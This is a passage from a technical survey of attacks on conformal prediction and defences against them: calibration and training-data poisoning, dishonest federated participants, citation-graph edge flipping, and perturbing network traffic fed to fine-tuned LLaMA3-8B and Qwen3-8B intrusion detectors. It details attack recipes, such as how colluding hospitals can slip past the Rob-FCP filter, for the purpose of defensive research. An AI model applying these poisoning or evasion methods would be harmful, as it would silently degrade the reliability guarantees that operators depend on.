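Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool with altered test images, but it doesn't protect the threshold. An attacker who corrupts the calibration set can change the prediction sets for all future inputs without altering the inputs themselves. The number of corrupted examples needed depends mainly on whether the attacker wants larger sets or lower coverage.

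### Ten scores out of 99

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose an attacker overwrites ten of the scores with 1, the highest possible THR score. Only 89 genuine scores remain, so the 90th smallest is now 1. No label can score above 1, so every prediction set contains every label. Overwriting nine scores wouldn't be enough, because the 90th smallest would still be a genuine score.

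Overwriting ten scores with 0 does much less damage. The zeros become the ten lowest scores, so the threshold becomes the 80th smallest of the 89 genuine scores. If the attacker picked the ten at random, coverage is 80/90, or 88.9%. An attacker who can see the scores would overwrite the ten highest instead. The threshold is then the 80th smallest of the original 99 scores, and coverage is 80%.

| Scores overwritten (of 99) | Random scores set to 1: coverage | Random scores set to 0: coverage | Highest scores set to 0: coverage |
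|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.7% | 89.5% | 85% |
| 9 | 98.9% | 89.0% | 81% |
| 10 | 100%, every label returned | 88.9% | 80% |
| 20 | 100%, every label returned | 87.5% | 70% |
| 40 | 100%, every label returned | 83.3% | 50% |
| 80 | 100%, every label returned | 50.0% | 10% |

An attacker can force full sets by overwriting α(n + 1) scores, rounded down, with high values. This is roughly an α share of the calibration set. Halving coverage takes about 45% of the scores if the attacker can replace the highest ones with low values, and more than 80% if the replaced scores are chosen at random. The threshold sits near the top of the ranking, so raising it to the maximum takes far fewer corrupted scores than lowering it substantially.

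A stricter coverage target lets an attacker inflate the threshold by corrupting a smaller fraction of the calibration data. At 99% coverage with 999 calibration examples, ten maximal scores are again enough, but they make up only 1% of the data.

### A formula for any corrupted share

The corrupted scores needn't all be 0 or 1. Let γ be the corrupted share of a large calibration set, and let F be the share of the corrupted scores that lie at or below the final threshold. By construction, 1 − α of all the scores, genuine and corrupted, lie at or below it. If corruption strikes examples at random, the share of genuine scores there equals coverage on clean test pictures, so

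(1 − γ) · coverage + γF = 1 − α

and therefore

coverage = (1 − α − γF) / (1 − γ)

If F is 1 − α, as it would be for uncorrupted scores, coverage stays on target. The attacker raises coverage most with F = 0 and lowers it most with F = 1. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, derive the same two extremes as limits on the threshold when γ is below α. They study regression, where the output is an interval of numbers, but this part of their argument depends only on the scores.

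If 5% of the calibration data is corrupted (γ = 5%) and the target coverage is 90%, coverage can rise by at most 4.7 percentage points and fall by at most 0.5. The ratio of the largest rise to the largest fall is (1 − α)/α, where 1 − α is the target coverage, so here it is nine to one.

How far the threshold moves depends on how densely the genuine scores lie around it. Suppose 5% of them fall in each interval of width 0.1 near the threshold of 0.80. The same corruption can then raise the threshold to about 0.89 or lower it to about 0.79. At 0.89, the clean cat picture's set grows from {cat} to {cat, dog}, because dog scores 0.85. If the scores were half as dense, the threshold could move about twice as far.

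*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also analyses the case where a small share of the calibration scores comes from another distribution. It bounds the expected shift in the threshold using the distance between the genuine and corrupted distributions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, that distance can be unlimited, and the bound also includes a factor that grows with the square root of the sample size. The bound can help when the corruption is mild, but it is of little use for analysing a worst-case attacker.

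### Corrupting labels and pictures instead of scores

An attacker who can't write scores has to change the examples behind them. Wrong labels enlarge sets almost as effectively as false scores. If someone relabels the cat picture as "rabbit", its score rises from 0.30 to 0.95. With 1,000 classes, the least likely label usually has a probability close to zero, so assigning such labels to ten of 99 calibration examples would produce nearly full sets. Careless annotation could have a similar but milder effect, since people tend to confuse classes that the model also gives a substantial probability.

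Lowering coverage through labels is harder. The attacker's best option is to give each picture the model's top label, which has the lowest score. Even if the attacker relabels the entire calibration set this way, the THR threshold still admits the top label for about 90% of clean pictures. Coverage therefore can't fall more than about ten points below the classifier's accuracy. For the ImageNet network that Gendler and colleagues tested, which has 75.69% accuracy, the minimum coverage would be about 66%.

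Changing the pictures can also raise or lower the threshold. The attacker can use PGD to make easy calibration pictures look hard, or reverse the gradient to make hard ones look easy. In the earlier example of attacked calibration, ten successful perturbations among 99 pictures were enough to push the threshold above 0.97. Here the number of pictures changed limits how many scores can move, and the perturbation budget limits how far each score can move.

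Zargarbashi and colleagues note that after an attack on calibration examples, coverage is close to the share of clean calibration scores at or below the poisoned threshold. An operator who keeps a trusted copy of the calibration data can therefore measure the attack's effect on coverage directly.

### Why poisoned training data is different

In split conformal prediction, training data affects the threshold only through the model. If the calibration set is clean, average coverage holds even when the model is poisoned, but the sets usually grow, as they do with any poor classifier. The older "full" version reuses the training data for calibration, so a poisoned training example can also break exchangeability.

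*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) accordingly sets separate limits on changes to training and calibration data. Zhang and colleagues also treat the two stages separately, and assume a stable learning method, in which replacing k of n training examples changes no prediction by more than Lk/n for a constant L. Corrupting a share γ of the training data then moves the threshold by at most about Lγ, apart from sampling error. They calculate L for a penalised linear model but not for a deep network, where a few well-chosen examples may change the predictions for particular inputs much more.

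### Poisoning a chosen picture's set

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that use training data to change the prediction sets of selected target pictures, without touching those pictures or the calibration set. In the black-box version, the attacker doesn't know the victim's model or training data, but can add a limited number of altered pictures to the data the developer collects. The attacker designs these pictures by training a substitute model on separate data from the same distribution.

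The attack is a two-level optimization problem. At the inner level, the developer trains a model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the poisoned examples so that this model gives the target pictures larger or smaller prediction sets. The attacker also tries to keep the top label correct and the true label in the set, which makes the change hard to notice.

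As with OPSA, the attacker needs a smooth substitute for set size, and here also for the threshold, which changes whenever the model does. Li and colleagues replace both with direct comparisons between scores. To add a label to a target picture's set, the attacker sums the amounts by which that label's score exceeds the scores of calibration examples the attacker holds, and trains the poison to reduce this sum. This moves the label towards the set smoothly, without computing a quantile at each step. A second term penalises any wrong label whose logit rises above the true label's.

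Solving the inner level exactly would mean retraining a network after every change to the poison. Li and colleagues instead use the difference between the gradients of the poisoned and original examples to estimate how the poison would shift the model's parameters. They then choose the poison so that it shifts the parameters in the direction that most helps the attack. Since the developer's training run may end at somewhat different parameters, they optimize the poison for the nearby model on which the attack works least well.

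The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with 90% target coverage, and poisoned between 0.5% and 8% of the training data. The poisoning could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The researchers then trained eight new networks from scratch and measured the prediction sets for the target images. The table shows the results of attacks meant to shrink THR sets on CIFAR-10. The targets' sets contained two labels before the attack, so they could shrink by at most 50%.

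| Share of training data poisoned | Reduction in set size | Average set size after the attack | Time to craft the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36% | 1.28 | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39% | 1.22 | 15 minutes |
| 2% | 46% | 1.08 | 19 minutes |

A slower version that also uses second derivatives reached 48% with 2% of the data poisoned, but took more than six hours. For RAPS, poisoning 2% of the data cut the targets' prediction sets from 2.84 labels to about 1.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the researchers tried to enlarge the sets, the attack did better than random-noise poison.

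Random noise also shrank the prediction sets. Li and colleagues report only that it reduced the CIFAR-10 sets by less than 32% at a 2% share, so a good part of the shrinkage may not come from the optimized poison. The choice of targets may be one cause. If the researchers selected pictures that had unusually large sets under the first model, a newly trained model would tend to give them smaller sets even without an attack.

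Overall coverage on CIFAR-10 stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model, as the theory predicts when calibration data is clean. The global threshold probably moved little, and the attack worked by changing the scores of the target images.

A change in set size does not necessarily mean harm. If {cat, dog} shrinks to {cat} and the picture shows a cat, the hospital that accepts single-label sets gets a correct answer with less work. The attack is dangerous when it removes the true label from the targets' sets. Li and colleagues say their method extends to removing chosen labels, correct or not, and such an attack on a few pictures would barely affect average coverage.

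### False reports from participants

Federated conformal prediction lets organizations such as hospitals calibrate a shared model without pooling their data. Each hospital computes nonconformity scores on its own examples and sends a summary to a server, which estimates one threshold for everyone. A dishonest hospital can therefore fabricate its scores directly. With ten hospitals holding equal amounts of data and a 90% coverage target, a single hospital that reports only maximal scores can make every prediction set include all possible labels.

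Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, tested three kinds of false report: scores all set to the minimum, scores all set to the maximum, and genuine scores with random noise added. ("Byzantine" describes participants who may behave arbitrarily.) The server knows how many examples each participant holds, so a dishonest participant can't outweigh everyone else by claiming a huge calibration set.

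Kang and colleagues use "coverage attack" for the attack that lowers coverage and shrinks sets, and "efficiency attack" for the one that makes sets include all or nearly all labels. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (Lari, Arablouei and Werner, 2026) swaps these names. Kang and colleagues also describe their coverage attack as reporting the largest scores, but with their score, one minus the label's probability, that would raise coverage. Their measurements match an attack that reports the smallest scores, so the description presumably has the sign reversed.

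The table gives results without any defence, on data that the researchers divided unevenly among the participants. The coverage range spans five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, PathMNIST and a collection of sleep recordings. The predictions come from the formula above with F = 1.

| Share of dishonest participants | Minimal reports: predicted coverage | Minimal reports: measured coverage | Maximal reports: CIFAR-10 set size | Maximal reports: Tiny-ImageNet set size | Noisy reports: CIFAR-10 set size |
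|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 89.7–90.2% | 2.31 | 42.4 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 88.9% | 88.7–89.2% | 8.81 | 146.7 | 2.52 |
| 20% | 87.5% | 85.7–87.6% | 10 | 199.0 | 2.90 |
| 30% | 85.7% | 84.4–86.4% | 10 | 200 | 3.15 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 80.5–83.7% | 10 | 200 | 3.86 |

The formula fits the measured coverage well. On the sleep recordings, by far the largest dataset, coverage was within 0.2 points of the prediction at every share. The largest error was on MNIST, where coverage was 80.5% at a 40% share, but another run with the same stated settings gave 83.3%. Uneven data may explain part of the scatter, because 40% of the participants don't necessarily hold 40% of the scores.

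It also explains why a 10% share didn't always produce full sets under maximal reports. For a 90% target, 10% is exactly the tipping point, so whether the threshold reaches the maximum depends on small differences in how much data the dishonest participants hold. By 30%, the sets were full on all five datasets.

Minimal reports are much harder to notice. With 40% of participants dishonest, Tiny-ImageNet sets shrank from 42.4 labels to 27.8, which an operator might see as an improvement. Coverage fell by about seven points, but detecting the drop requires fresh labelled data from a trusted source.

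Noise raised coverage, to 97.0% on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the data was corrupted. With the paper's noise level, a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 0.70 has a 42% chance of landing above a threshold of 0.80. Most genuine scores start below the threshold, so noise moves more of them above it than below it. The PathMNIST results for noise are unreliable because the paper gives two very different average set sizes, 6.29 and 1.42 labels, for the same undefended test with 30% of the data corrupted.

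Dishonest participants can also corrupt the shared model during training. Lari and colleagues prove for linear regression that the resulting change in the threshold is at most proportional to the square root of the error in the model's parameters. The bound doesn't give the direction of the change, though in their experiments worse models generally had wider intervals.

Both groups propose filters that discard reports unlike the others, which suits the crude attacks in these tests. But under the formula, any score below the final threshold lowers coverage as much as a zero does. A hospital could therefore report nine tenths of its scores honestly, replace only the highest tenth with ordinary-looking values, and lower coverage about as far as if every score it sent had been zero.

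## Can prediction sets be protected against corrupted data?

Suppose an operator suspects that someone has altered up to three of the 99 calibration scores, but doesn't know which ones. Raising the threshold restores the 90% guarantee. The clean threshold was the 90th smallest of the original scores. At least 90 of the 93 smallest scores the operator now sees are unaltered, so the clean threshold can't be above the 93rd. Using the 93rd smallest score therefore keeps coverage at 90% or more on clean test pictures. If nobody altered the scores, coverage rises to about 93% and the sets grow a little.

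### Allowing for the worst threshold

CAS, the smoothing method described earlier as a test-time defence, refines this argument by limiting how far each score can have moved. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the attacker altered at most k calibration pictures, each within an ℓ2 budget, or changed at most k labels. The operator uses the highest threshold that any data set within that budget of the received one would give. The clean data set is one of these, because the attacker's changes can be reversed within the same budget, so the threshold is at least as high as the clean one.

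If a picture was altered, the smoothing bounds limit the range of its score. If a label was altered, the original score must be one that the classifier gives to another label for the same picture, so no smoothing is needed. The paper solves both cases as integer programs, which takes a few minutes. Trying each candidate threshold in turn would also work, because only the order of the scores matters.

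The operator can combine this threshold with the test-time correction described earlier to guard against altered test pictures as well. The two corrections are independent, so coverage holds even if the attacker both corrupts the data and alters test pictures, but each correction adds labels to the prediction sets.

The table gives the results for changed labels on CIFAR-10, with a 90% target.

| Labels changed | Ordinary coverage, attacked | Corrected coverage, attacked | Corrected coverage, clean | Corrected set size, clean |
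|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 92.3% | 1.62 |

The calibration sets apparently held only 100 to 150 examples, so two labels are 1% to 2% of the data. Changing one label lowered ordinary conformal prediction's coverage by 2.5 percentage points, but a shift of one rank in a set of that size should lower it by at most about one point. This test may have used fewer examples.

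Protecting against three altered calibration pictures gave sets of 1.84 labels at a budget of 0.12 and 1.76 at 0.25. The budget has little effect because three changes can move the threshold by at most three ranks. It matters greatly when the attacker can alter every calibration picture, as was allowed for the much larger CAS sets reported earlier.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence and uses only ordinary-looking scores, but it covers only attacks that exclude the true label. An attacker who wants larger sets can exploit the correction. If the operator allows for five arbitrary changes among 99 scores, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. An attacker who overwrites five low scores with 1 fills ranks 95 to 99, which raises the threshold to 1 and puts every label in every set. Without the defence, the attacker would have to overwrite ten scores. CAS also assumes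 that the attacker doesn't add or delete examples.

### Guarantees for a single set

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* addresses both kinds of attack by assessing each image's prediction set separately. It calls a set "coverage reliable" if no attack within a given budget can remove a label from it, and "size reliable" if no such attack can add one. The budget limits how many examples an attacker can add, delete or relabel, and altering an image counts as one deletion and one addition.

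Size reliability prevents inflation, so a size-reliable {cat} can't become {cat, dog, fox}. If the set is also coverage reliable, the hospital that accepts single-label sets gets the same answer it would have gotten from clean data. That answer may still be wrong, because the guarantees also preserve sets that omit the true label.

The paper computes these guarantees from clean data, but an operator has only the data received, which may already be corrupted. If no change within the budget could remove a label from the set computed from that data, the clean set must contain all the same labels, so the first guarantee now means that the attacker hasn't added any. Likewise, a guarantee that no such change could add a label now means that the attacker hasn't removed any.

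The method, called reliable prediction sets (RPS), protects the calibration stage by voting:

1. Split the calibration data into partitions according to the sum of each picture's pixel values. Adding or deleting one picture then affects only one partition.
2. Compute a threshold and a prediction set from each partition.
3. Return the labels that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 partitions and a 90% target, the paper's formula requires at least 18.

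All the sets use the same scores, so a label appears in at least 18 of them exactly when its score is at or below the fifth-lowest of the 22 thresholds. The proof assumes that one poisoned example can move one threshold anywhere. Four poisoned examples can therefore corrupt four thresholds, but a label that was in all 22 sets will still be in at least 18. With five poisoned examples, the guarantee against removal fails for every nonempty prediction set. The attacker has to corrupt 18 partitions to add a label that was in none of the sets.

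The researchers tested RPS on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration pictures. The certified share is the share of test pictures for which the guarantee holds.

| Poisoned examples | Guarantee | Certified share | Clean coverage | Clean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calibration | No label removed | Over 93% | 90.2% | 0.94 |
| 15 calibration | No label added | Over 87% | 90.2% | 0.94 |
| 4 training | No label removed | Over 34% | 90.7% | 3.18 |
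| 3 training and 3 calibration | No label removed | Over 31% | 92% | 3.41 |

The sets contained 0.94 labels on average, so at least 6% of them were empty. An empty set is coverage reliable under the paper's definition because it has no label that could be removed, so part of the 93% may be useless to a user.

### Is the calibration vote worth having?

The proof that voting keeps coverage at 90% on clean data wrongly assumes that the votes are independent. They all concern the same picture, and if that picture is hard, many sets tend to omit its true label. At this target, the method allows partitions as small as nine examples. If 22 partitions of that size each gave exactly 90% coverage, the vote would give about 84%. The partitions in the experiment had about 45 examples each, and measured coverage was 90.2%, so the flaw did little harm there.

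The assumption that one example can ruin a partition is also very pessimistic, because in a partition of 45, one changed example moves the threshold by at most one rank. Applying the same rank argument to all 1,000 examples together gives a stronger guarantee without any vote. Four changes can lower the pooled threshold only from the 901st smallest score to the 897th. A set can lose a label only if that label's score lies in this gap, as the correct label's does for about 0.4% of pictures. Some wrong labels' scores will too, but the sets contain so few labels that ordinary conformal prediction would probably be certified for about 99% of pictures.

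Voting can help an attacker who knows how the partitions work. The attacker could pick five partitions and replace the five highest scores in each with ordinary values somewhat below the threshold. These 25 changes lower all five thresholds to roughly the 80th percentile of the clean scores. The fifth-lowest threshold falls with them, so coverage drops to about 80%. With pooled data, the same loss takes about 100 changes.

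### Voting among classifiers

Partitioning is more useful for the training data, where a simple rank argument isn't available. RPS trains a separate classifier on each of 100 partitions and scores a label by the share of classifiers that choose it. One poisoned training example can affect only one classifier, so it can change at most one of the 100 votes. RPS then applies a softmax to the vote shares, which the researchers found necessary to avoid very large sets.

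To certify a set, the operator computes the best and worst scores each label could get if up to four votes moved towards or away from it. Doing the same for every calibration picture gives the highest and lowest possible thresholds. A label is safe from removal if even its worst score passes the strictest threshold. When both data sets may be poisoned, the operator counts the calibration partitions in which the label passes this test, subtracts the number of poisoned calibration examples, and checks that enough votes remain.

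This calculation assumes the attacker can choose a different set of four classifiers to corrupt for each calibration picture. In reality, the same four are corrupted for every picture, so the true protected share is probably higher than 34%.

This protection weakens the classifiers, because each one is trained on only about 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The average prediction set has more than three labels even without an attack. The paper reports that the loss of accuracy is a bigger problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

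The protection is also small compared with the attacks researchers have tested. The lowest poisoning rate in the experiments by Li and colleagues was 0.5%, or 250 pictures if the developer uses the full CIFAR-10 training set. An attacker with that many pictures could place at least two in each of the 100 partitions, because changing one pixel value by one step moves a picture to the next partition.

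### Dropping suspicious participants

When hospitals calibrate a shared model together, a single dishonest one can corrupt thousands of scores, far more than these certificates allow. Kang and colleagues therefore try to identify the dishonest participants and exclude them. Their method, Rob-FCP, has four steps:

1. Each participant sends a histogram, the share of its scores that falls in each of H bins.
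2. The server computes the distance between every pair of histograms.
3. For each participant, it averages the distances to the K_b − 1 nearest others, where K_b is the number of honest participants.
4. It keeps the K_b participants with the lowest averages and computes the threshold from their histograms.

Honest participants must be in the majority. If the server doesn't know how many participants are honest, it can estimate the number by fitting a normal distribution to the histograms that seem to come from honest participants. The estimate is reliable only if the dishonest participants' histograms lie far from the rest.

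The table shows results when 40% of participants were dishonest. The coverage ranges span the same five datasets as before. With only honest participants, prediction sets averaged 2.31 labels on CIFAR-10 and 42.4 on Tiny-ImageNet.

| Dishonest reports | Coverage, no filter | Coverage, Rob-FCP | CIFAR-10 set size, no filter | CIFAR-10 set size, Rob-FCP | Tiny-ImageNet set size, no filter | Tiny-ImageNet set size, Rob-FCP |
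|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal scores | 80.5–83.7% | 89.7–90.3% | 1.76 | 2.32 | 27.8 | 43.5 |
| Maximal scores | 100% | 89.2–90.4% | 10 | 2.35 | 200 | 43.7 |
| Added noise | 93.7–100% | 90.0–92.8% | 3.86 | 2.62 | 61.5 | 54.9 |

The filter almost completely undoes the two crude attacks. Noisy reports are harder to filter out because they look more like honest ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the filter removed only about a third of the extra labels they caused.

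### What does the coverage bound promise?

Kang and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − β, coverage differs from the target by at most

P + N_m σ / (n_b(1 − τ)) + a small term for rounding scores into bins

where P = (Hz / 2√n_b) · (1 + 2N_m / (n_b(1 − τ)))

Here N_m is the total number of scores held by dishonest participants, n_b is the smallest number held by any honest participant, and τ is the ratio of dishonest to honest participants. The quantity σ is the largest difference between the true score distributions of two honest participants, and z is a normal quantile that depends on β, H and K_b.

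Suppose there are ten hospitals with 1,000 scores each, four of the hospitals are dishonest, and the method uses ten bins. With β = 0.1, z is about 3.1 and P is about 12, or 1,200 percentage points. Each hospital would need several hundred million scores to bring P down to two percentage points. The paper nevertheless describes its bounds as tight on Tiny-ImageNet. It also derives a sharper version, which may be the one it plotted.

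According to the paper, coverage approaches the target as honest participants collect more data. This holds for P if all the hospitals' datasets grow together, but the σ term stays the same. In the example, that term equals 12σ, so even a difference of 0.01 between honest hospitals allows a coverage error of 12 percentage points.

### Colluding within the normal range

Kang and colleagues argue that a dishonest report is either different enough from the honest ones for the filter to remove it or so similar that it does limited harm. The possible harm depends on whether the dishonest participants cooperate.

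If the four dishonest hospitals all send the same histogram, each has three neighbours at distance zero, and only two of its five nearest neighbours are honest. Its average distance to those five is therefore 2/5 of its distance to the two honest ones. This means the dishonest histograms can be up to 2.5 times as far from the honest ones as the honest ones are from each other, and still look more honest. The same factor appears in the paper's proof, and it rises to 25 when 49 of 100 participants are dishonest.

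Suppose each of the ten bins holds about a tenth of the honest scores. Sampling error makes two honest histograms differ by about 0.11 in total. If the colluders move their highest tenth of scores into the lower bins in proportion, all their reported scores stay within the normal range, and their histograms differ from an honest hospital's by about 0.21, which is less than 2.5 × 0.11. Rob-FCP would keep all four colluders and drop four of the six honest hospitals. Coverage would fall to about 84%, compared with 86% if the server had used no filter.

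This calculation assumes that the honest hospitals see the same kinds of patients. Differences between them would let the colluders alter their reports further without standing out. Kang and colleagues found that Rob-FCP withstood a mimic attack, which copies honest reports, but that result doesn't show whether it would withstand colluders who shift the top tenth of an honest report.

### Partial sharing

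In a method submitted in February 2026, Lari and colleagues use a similar filter but rank each participant by its distance to the farthest others. Colluders then no longer benefit from sending identical reports, because their distances to one another don't count toward the ranking. In the ten-hospital example, the colluders' average distance would be about 0.21 and the honest hospitals' just under 0.20, so the filter would tend to identify the colluders, but by a narrow margin. An honest hospital with unusual patients could easily have a higher average than the colluders.

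The number of bins also affects how many dishonest participants the filter catches. In a test where 20 of 100 participants sent noisy reports, it caught just under three quarters of them with 25 bins and at least 97% with 100. Weaker noise was harder to detect, and the researchers don't claim protection against attackers who fully adapt to the defence.

The method's main addition protects training. In each round, a participant exchanges only a random subset of the model's parameters with the server. If participants share 30% of the parameters, the random noise that a dishonest one adds to its update has on average 30% of the energy it would have with full sharing. The proof assumes that the noise doesn't depend on which parameters are shared, so an attacker who knows the selection could do more damage.

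Lari and colleagues tested the method only on regression, including predicting the temperature at which materials become superconducting and the year songs were released, and left classification to future work. On simulated data with 20% of participants dishonest, coverage was 90.0% and the intervals were about 14% narrower than with Rob-FCP.

In the same kind of test, a standard defence that takes the median of the participants' values for each parameter gave much narrower intervals. Their width was 0.44 with full sharing, compared with 1.62 for partial sharing at 20%. Rob-FCP with full sharing also gave narrower intervals than partial sharing against a stealthier attack, whose updates stay within the normal spread of honest ones. The researchers recommend partial sharing against this stealthier attack only when communication is limited.

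## Do these attacks work beyond image classifiers?

The coverage guarantee depends only on scores, so an attacker can break it for any kind of data by changing the scores after calibration. The attacker can add or remove links in a citation network, or send traffic in a different pattern on a computer network. A language model may change its answer because other agents in the conversation disagree with it.

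### Flipping links in a graph

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges. In CoraML, a common test graph, the nodes are 2,810 machine-learning papers, the 7,981 edges are citations, and the task is to assign each paper to one of seven subfields. A graph neural network classifies a paper using its own words and those of the papers linked to it. A two-layer network uses the words of all papers within two citation links, so adding one citation can change the scores of many papers.

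Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, describe an attack that adds and deletes edges. Gradients are a poor guide here, because an edge is either present or absent, and two flips that each help the attacker can cancel out when combined. EvA uses a genetic algorithm instead:

1. Create 1,024 candidates, each a random list of edges to flip within the budget.
2. Apply each candidate to the graph, run the network and measure the result.
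3. Combine parts of the better candidates into new ones, and replace a few flips at random.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 500 times.

The attacker can minimise coverage or maximise average set size directly, without the smooth substitute that OPSA needs. This works for a group of nodes but not for a single node, whose coverage is either 0 or 1, so the search cannot measure partial progress.

Changing a test image doesn't affect the calibration scores. In a graph, however, test and calibration nodes can be neighbours, so adding or removing one edge can change the scores of both. Suppose an attacker links a test paper in a citation graph to a calibration paper from another subfield. The test paper's true label may get a higher score, which helps exclude it from the prediction set. But the calibration paper's score may also rise, which raises the threshold and lets labels back into the set.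 An attack meant to exclude the true label therefore needs edge changes that raise the test scores while keeping the calibration scores low.

Recomputing the threshold on the attacked graph doesn't restore the guarantee, because the attack singles out the test nodes. Bojchevski (2026) explains that the scores are exchangeable if the whole graph is given and the calibration labels are exchangeable, but not if new nodes or edges arrive between calibration and prediction, even without an attack. Updating the threshold as the graph grows fixes this if the nodes themselves are exchangeable, but they aren't when an attacker targets particular nodes.

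On the CoraML citation graph, coverage drops quickly as the attacker is allowed to change more edges, but more slowly if the network was adversarially trained. A separate attack increases the average prediction set size for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The paper plots these results without printing the values, but it does report an ordinary network's accuracy on the same graph. PRBCD is the strongest earlier gradient attack.

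| Edge budget | Accuracy under PRBCD | Accuracy under EvA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% |

As with images, coverage may fall less than accuracy. The attack budget is a share of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, which are papers. If a tenth of the papers are attacked, roughly 1,500 edges touch them, so a 5% budget allows about 75 edge flips.

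The attacker needs the true labels of the test nodes to compute coverage, and those of the calibration nodes to compute the threshold. In the experiments, the defender drew the calibration set from a pool of 60% of all nodes, and the attack used the whole pool. A full run of the attack also evaluates about 500,000 altered graphs, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues concede that this many model runs may be unrealistic.

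### Recalibrating an intrusion detector

An intrusion detector labels each network connection as harmless or as a type of attack, using figures such as packet counts, byte counts and timings. The sender controls some of these figures, while others depend on the machine that replies. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studies language models fine-tuned to read the figures as text and choose among five labels. It uses the THR score and a target coverage of 95%.

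In the main experiment, the attacker changes each controllable feature by a random amount within a budget. Software then recalculates the dependent features so that, for example, a packet rate still matches the packet count and duration. Traffic-aware calibration makes the same kind of random changes to the calibration connections before computing the threshold. This is attacked calibration with random changes instead of PGD, and the guarantee holds for the same reason.

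The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B, averaged over three samples of 300 calibration and 300 test connections. "Weighted" is a standard correction that keeps the clean calibration data but gives more weight to examples resembling the perturbed traffic.

| Benchmark | Budget | Coverage, clean threshold | Coverage, weighted | Coverage, traffic-aware | Set size, traffic-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
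| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% | Close to 1 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.30 | 83.7% | 89.7% | 94.7% | Close to 1 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.15 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% | 4.21 |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.30 | 36.1% | 35.3% | 96.8% | 4.54 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.15 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% | At least 2.4 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.30 | 8.0% | 50.9% | 94.2% | At least 2.4 |

Li describes the RT-IoT2022 sets only as broad. The minimum of 2.4 follows from the model's ranking of the true label, which came first for about 15% of perturbed connections and fifth (last) for about 8%. On CIC-IDS-2018, random scores would need sets averaging 4.75 of the five labels to reach 95% coverage, so sets of 4.21 to 4.54 labels give an analyst very little information. On HIKARI-2021, the true label always ranked first or second, so small sets were enough.

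Random changes damage network traffic classification much more than random noise damages image classification. A connection has dozens of features instead of thousands of pixel values, so a random change is probably more likely to hit a feature that affects the classification. The weighted correction fails when clean and perturbed traffic hardly overlap, because a few calibration examples then carry nearly all the weight. At a budget of 0.30, its coverage on the three RT-IoT2022 samples was 16%, 73% and 64%.

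Average coverage also hid low coverage on rare types of attack. After traffic-aware calibration, coverage was as low as 48% for one class on HIKARI-2021 and 60% for one class on CIC-IDS-2018. Using a separate threshold for each class raised these figures to 98% and 94%, but made the prediction sets larger on HIKARI-2021.

An attacker who chooses the changes can still push coverage below the target despite the recalibrated threshold. Li tested an attacker who tries 20 random changes to each connection, queries the detector's score for the true label each time, and keeps the one with the worst score. On CIC-IDS-2018, coverage fell to about 87.5% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76.0% and 78.8% for Qwen3-8B. When the attacker used a substitute model to choose the changes instead, coverage stayed near the target, although the changes made 66% to 72% of the correct predictions wrong.

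### Hiding the features an attacker can change

The second defence leaves the controllable features out of the model's input. The operator also has to remove every feature computed from them. Li identifies these by changing the controllable features at random, recalculating the other features, and checking which of those change. On RT-IoT2022, five features were left. Four describe the replying machine's traffic, and the fifth is the duration of the connection.

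If no allowed change alters the input the model receives, none can alter the prediction set, even if the attacker knows the model, the threshold and the true label. In terms of certified sets, the largest possible score change M is zero, so the threshold needs no correction. Because the whole set stays the same, the attacker also can't inflate it, which certified coverage doesn't rule out.

The table gives results for the attack with 20 tries at a budget of 0.15. The ranges cover three models, and the middle row covers only LLaMA3-8B.

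| Features the model reads | Clean accuracy | Clean set size | Coverage lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.4–99.6% | 0.94–0.96 | 94–96 points |
| All except the controllable ones | 94.2% | About 1 | 0.5–1.0 points |
| Only those that never moved | 85.7–92.2% | 1.10–1.44 | None |

The model received identical text in all 180 rounds of attack on the third version. That confirms the software works as intended but doesn't test whether the list of controllable features is right, because the simulated attacker followed the same list.

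The exact guarantee holds only if that list is complete, and connection duration is a doubtful entry. The paper's general description includes durations among the features an attacker can control, and a sender can usually prolong a connection by pausing. The replying machine's packet count may also depend on what the sender asks for. Random probing could miss a dependency that appears only under unusual changes. The guarantee also requires that calibration and clean test connections be exchangeable, and that the system score every connection on the restricted features, never switching back to the full set to improve accuracy.

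### Agents that agree on a wrong answer

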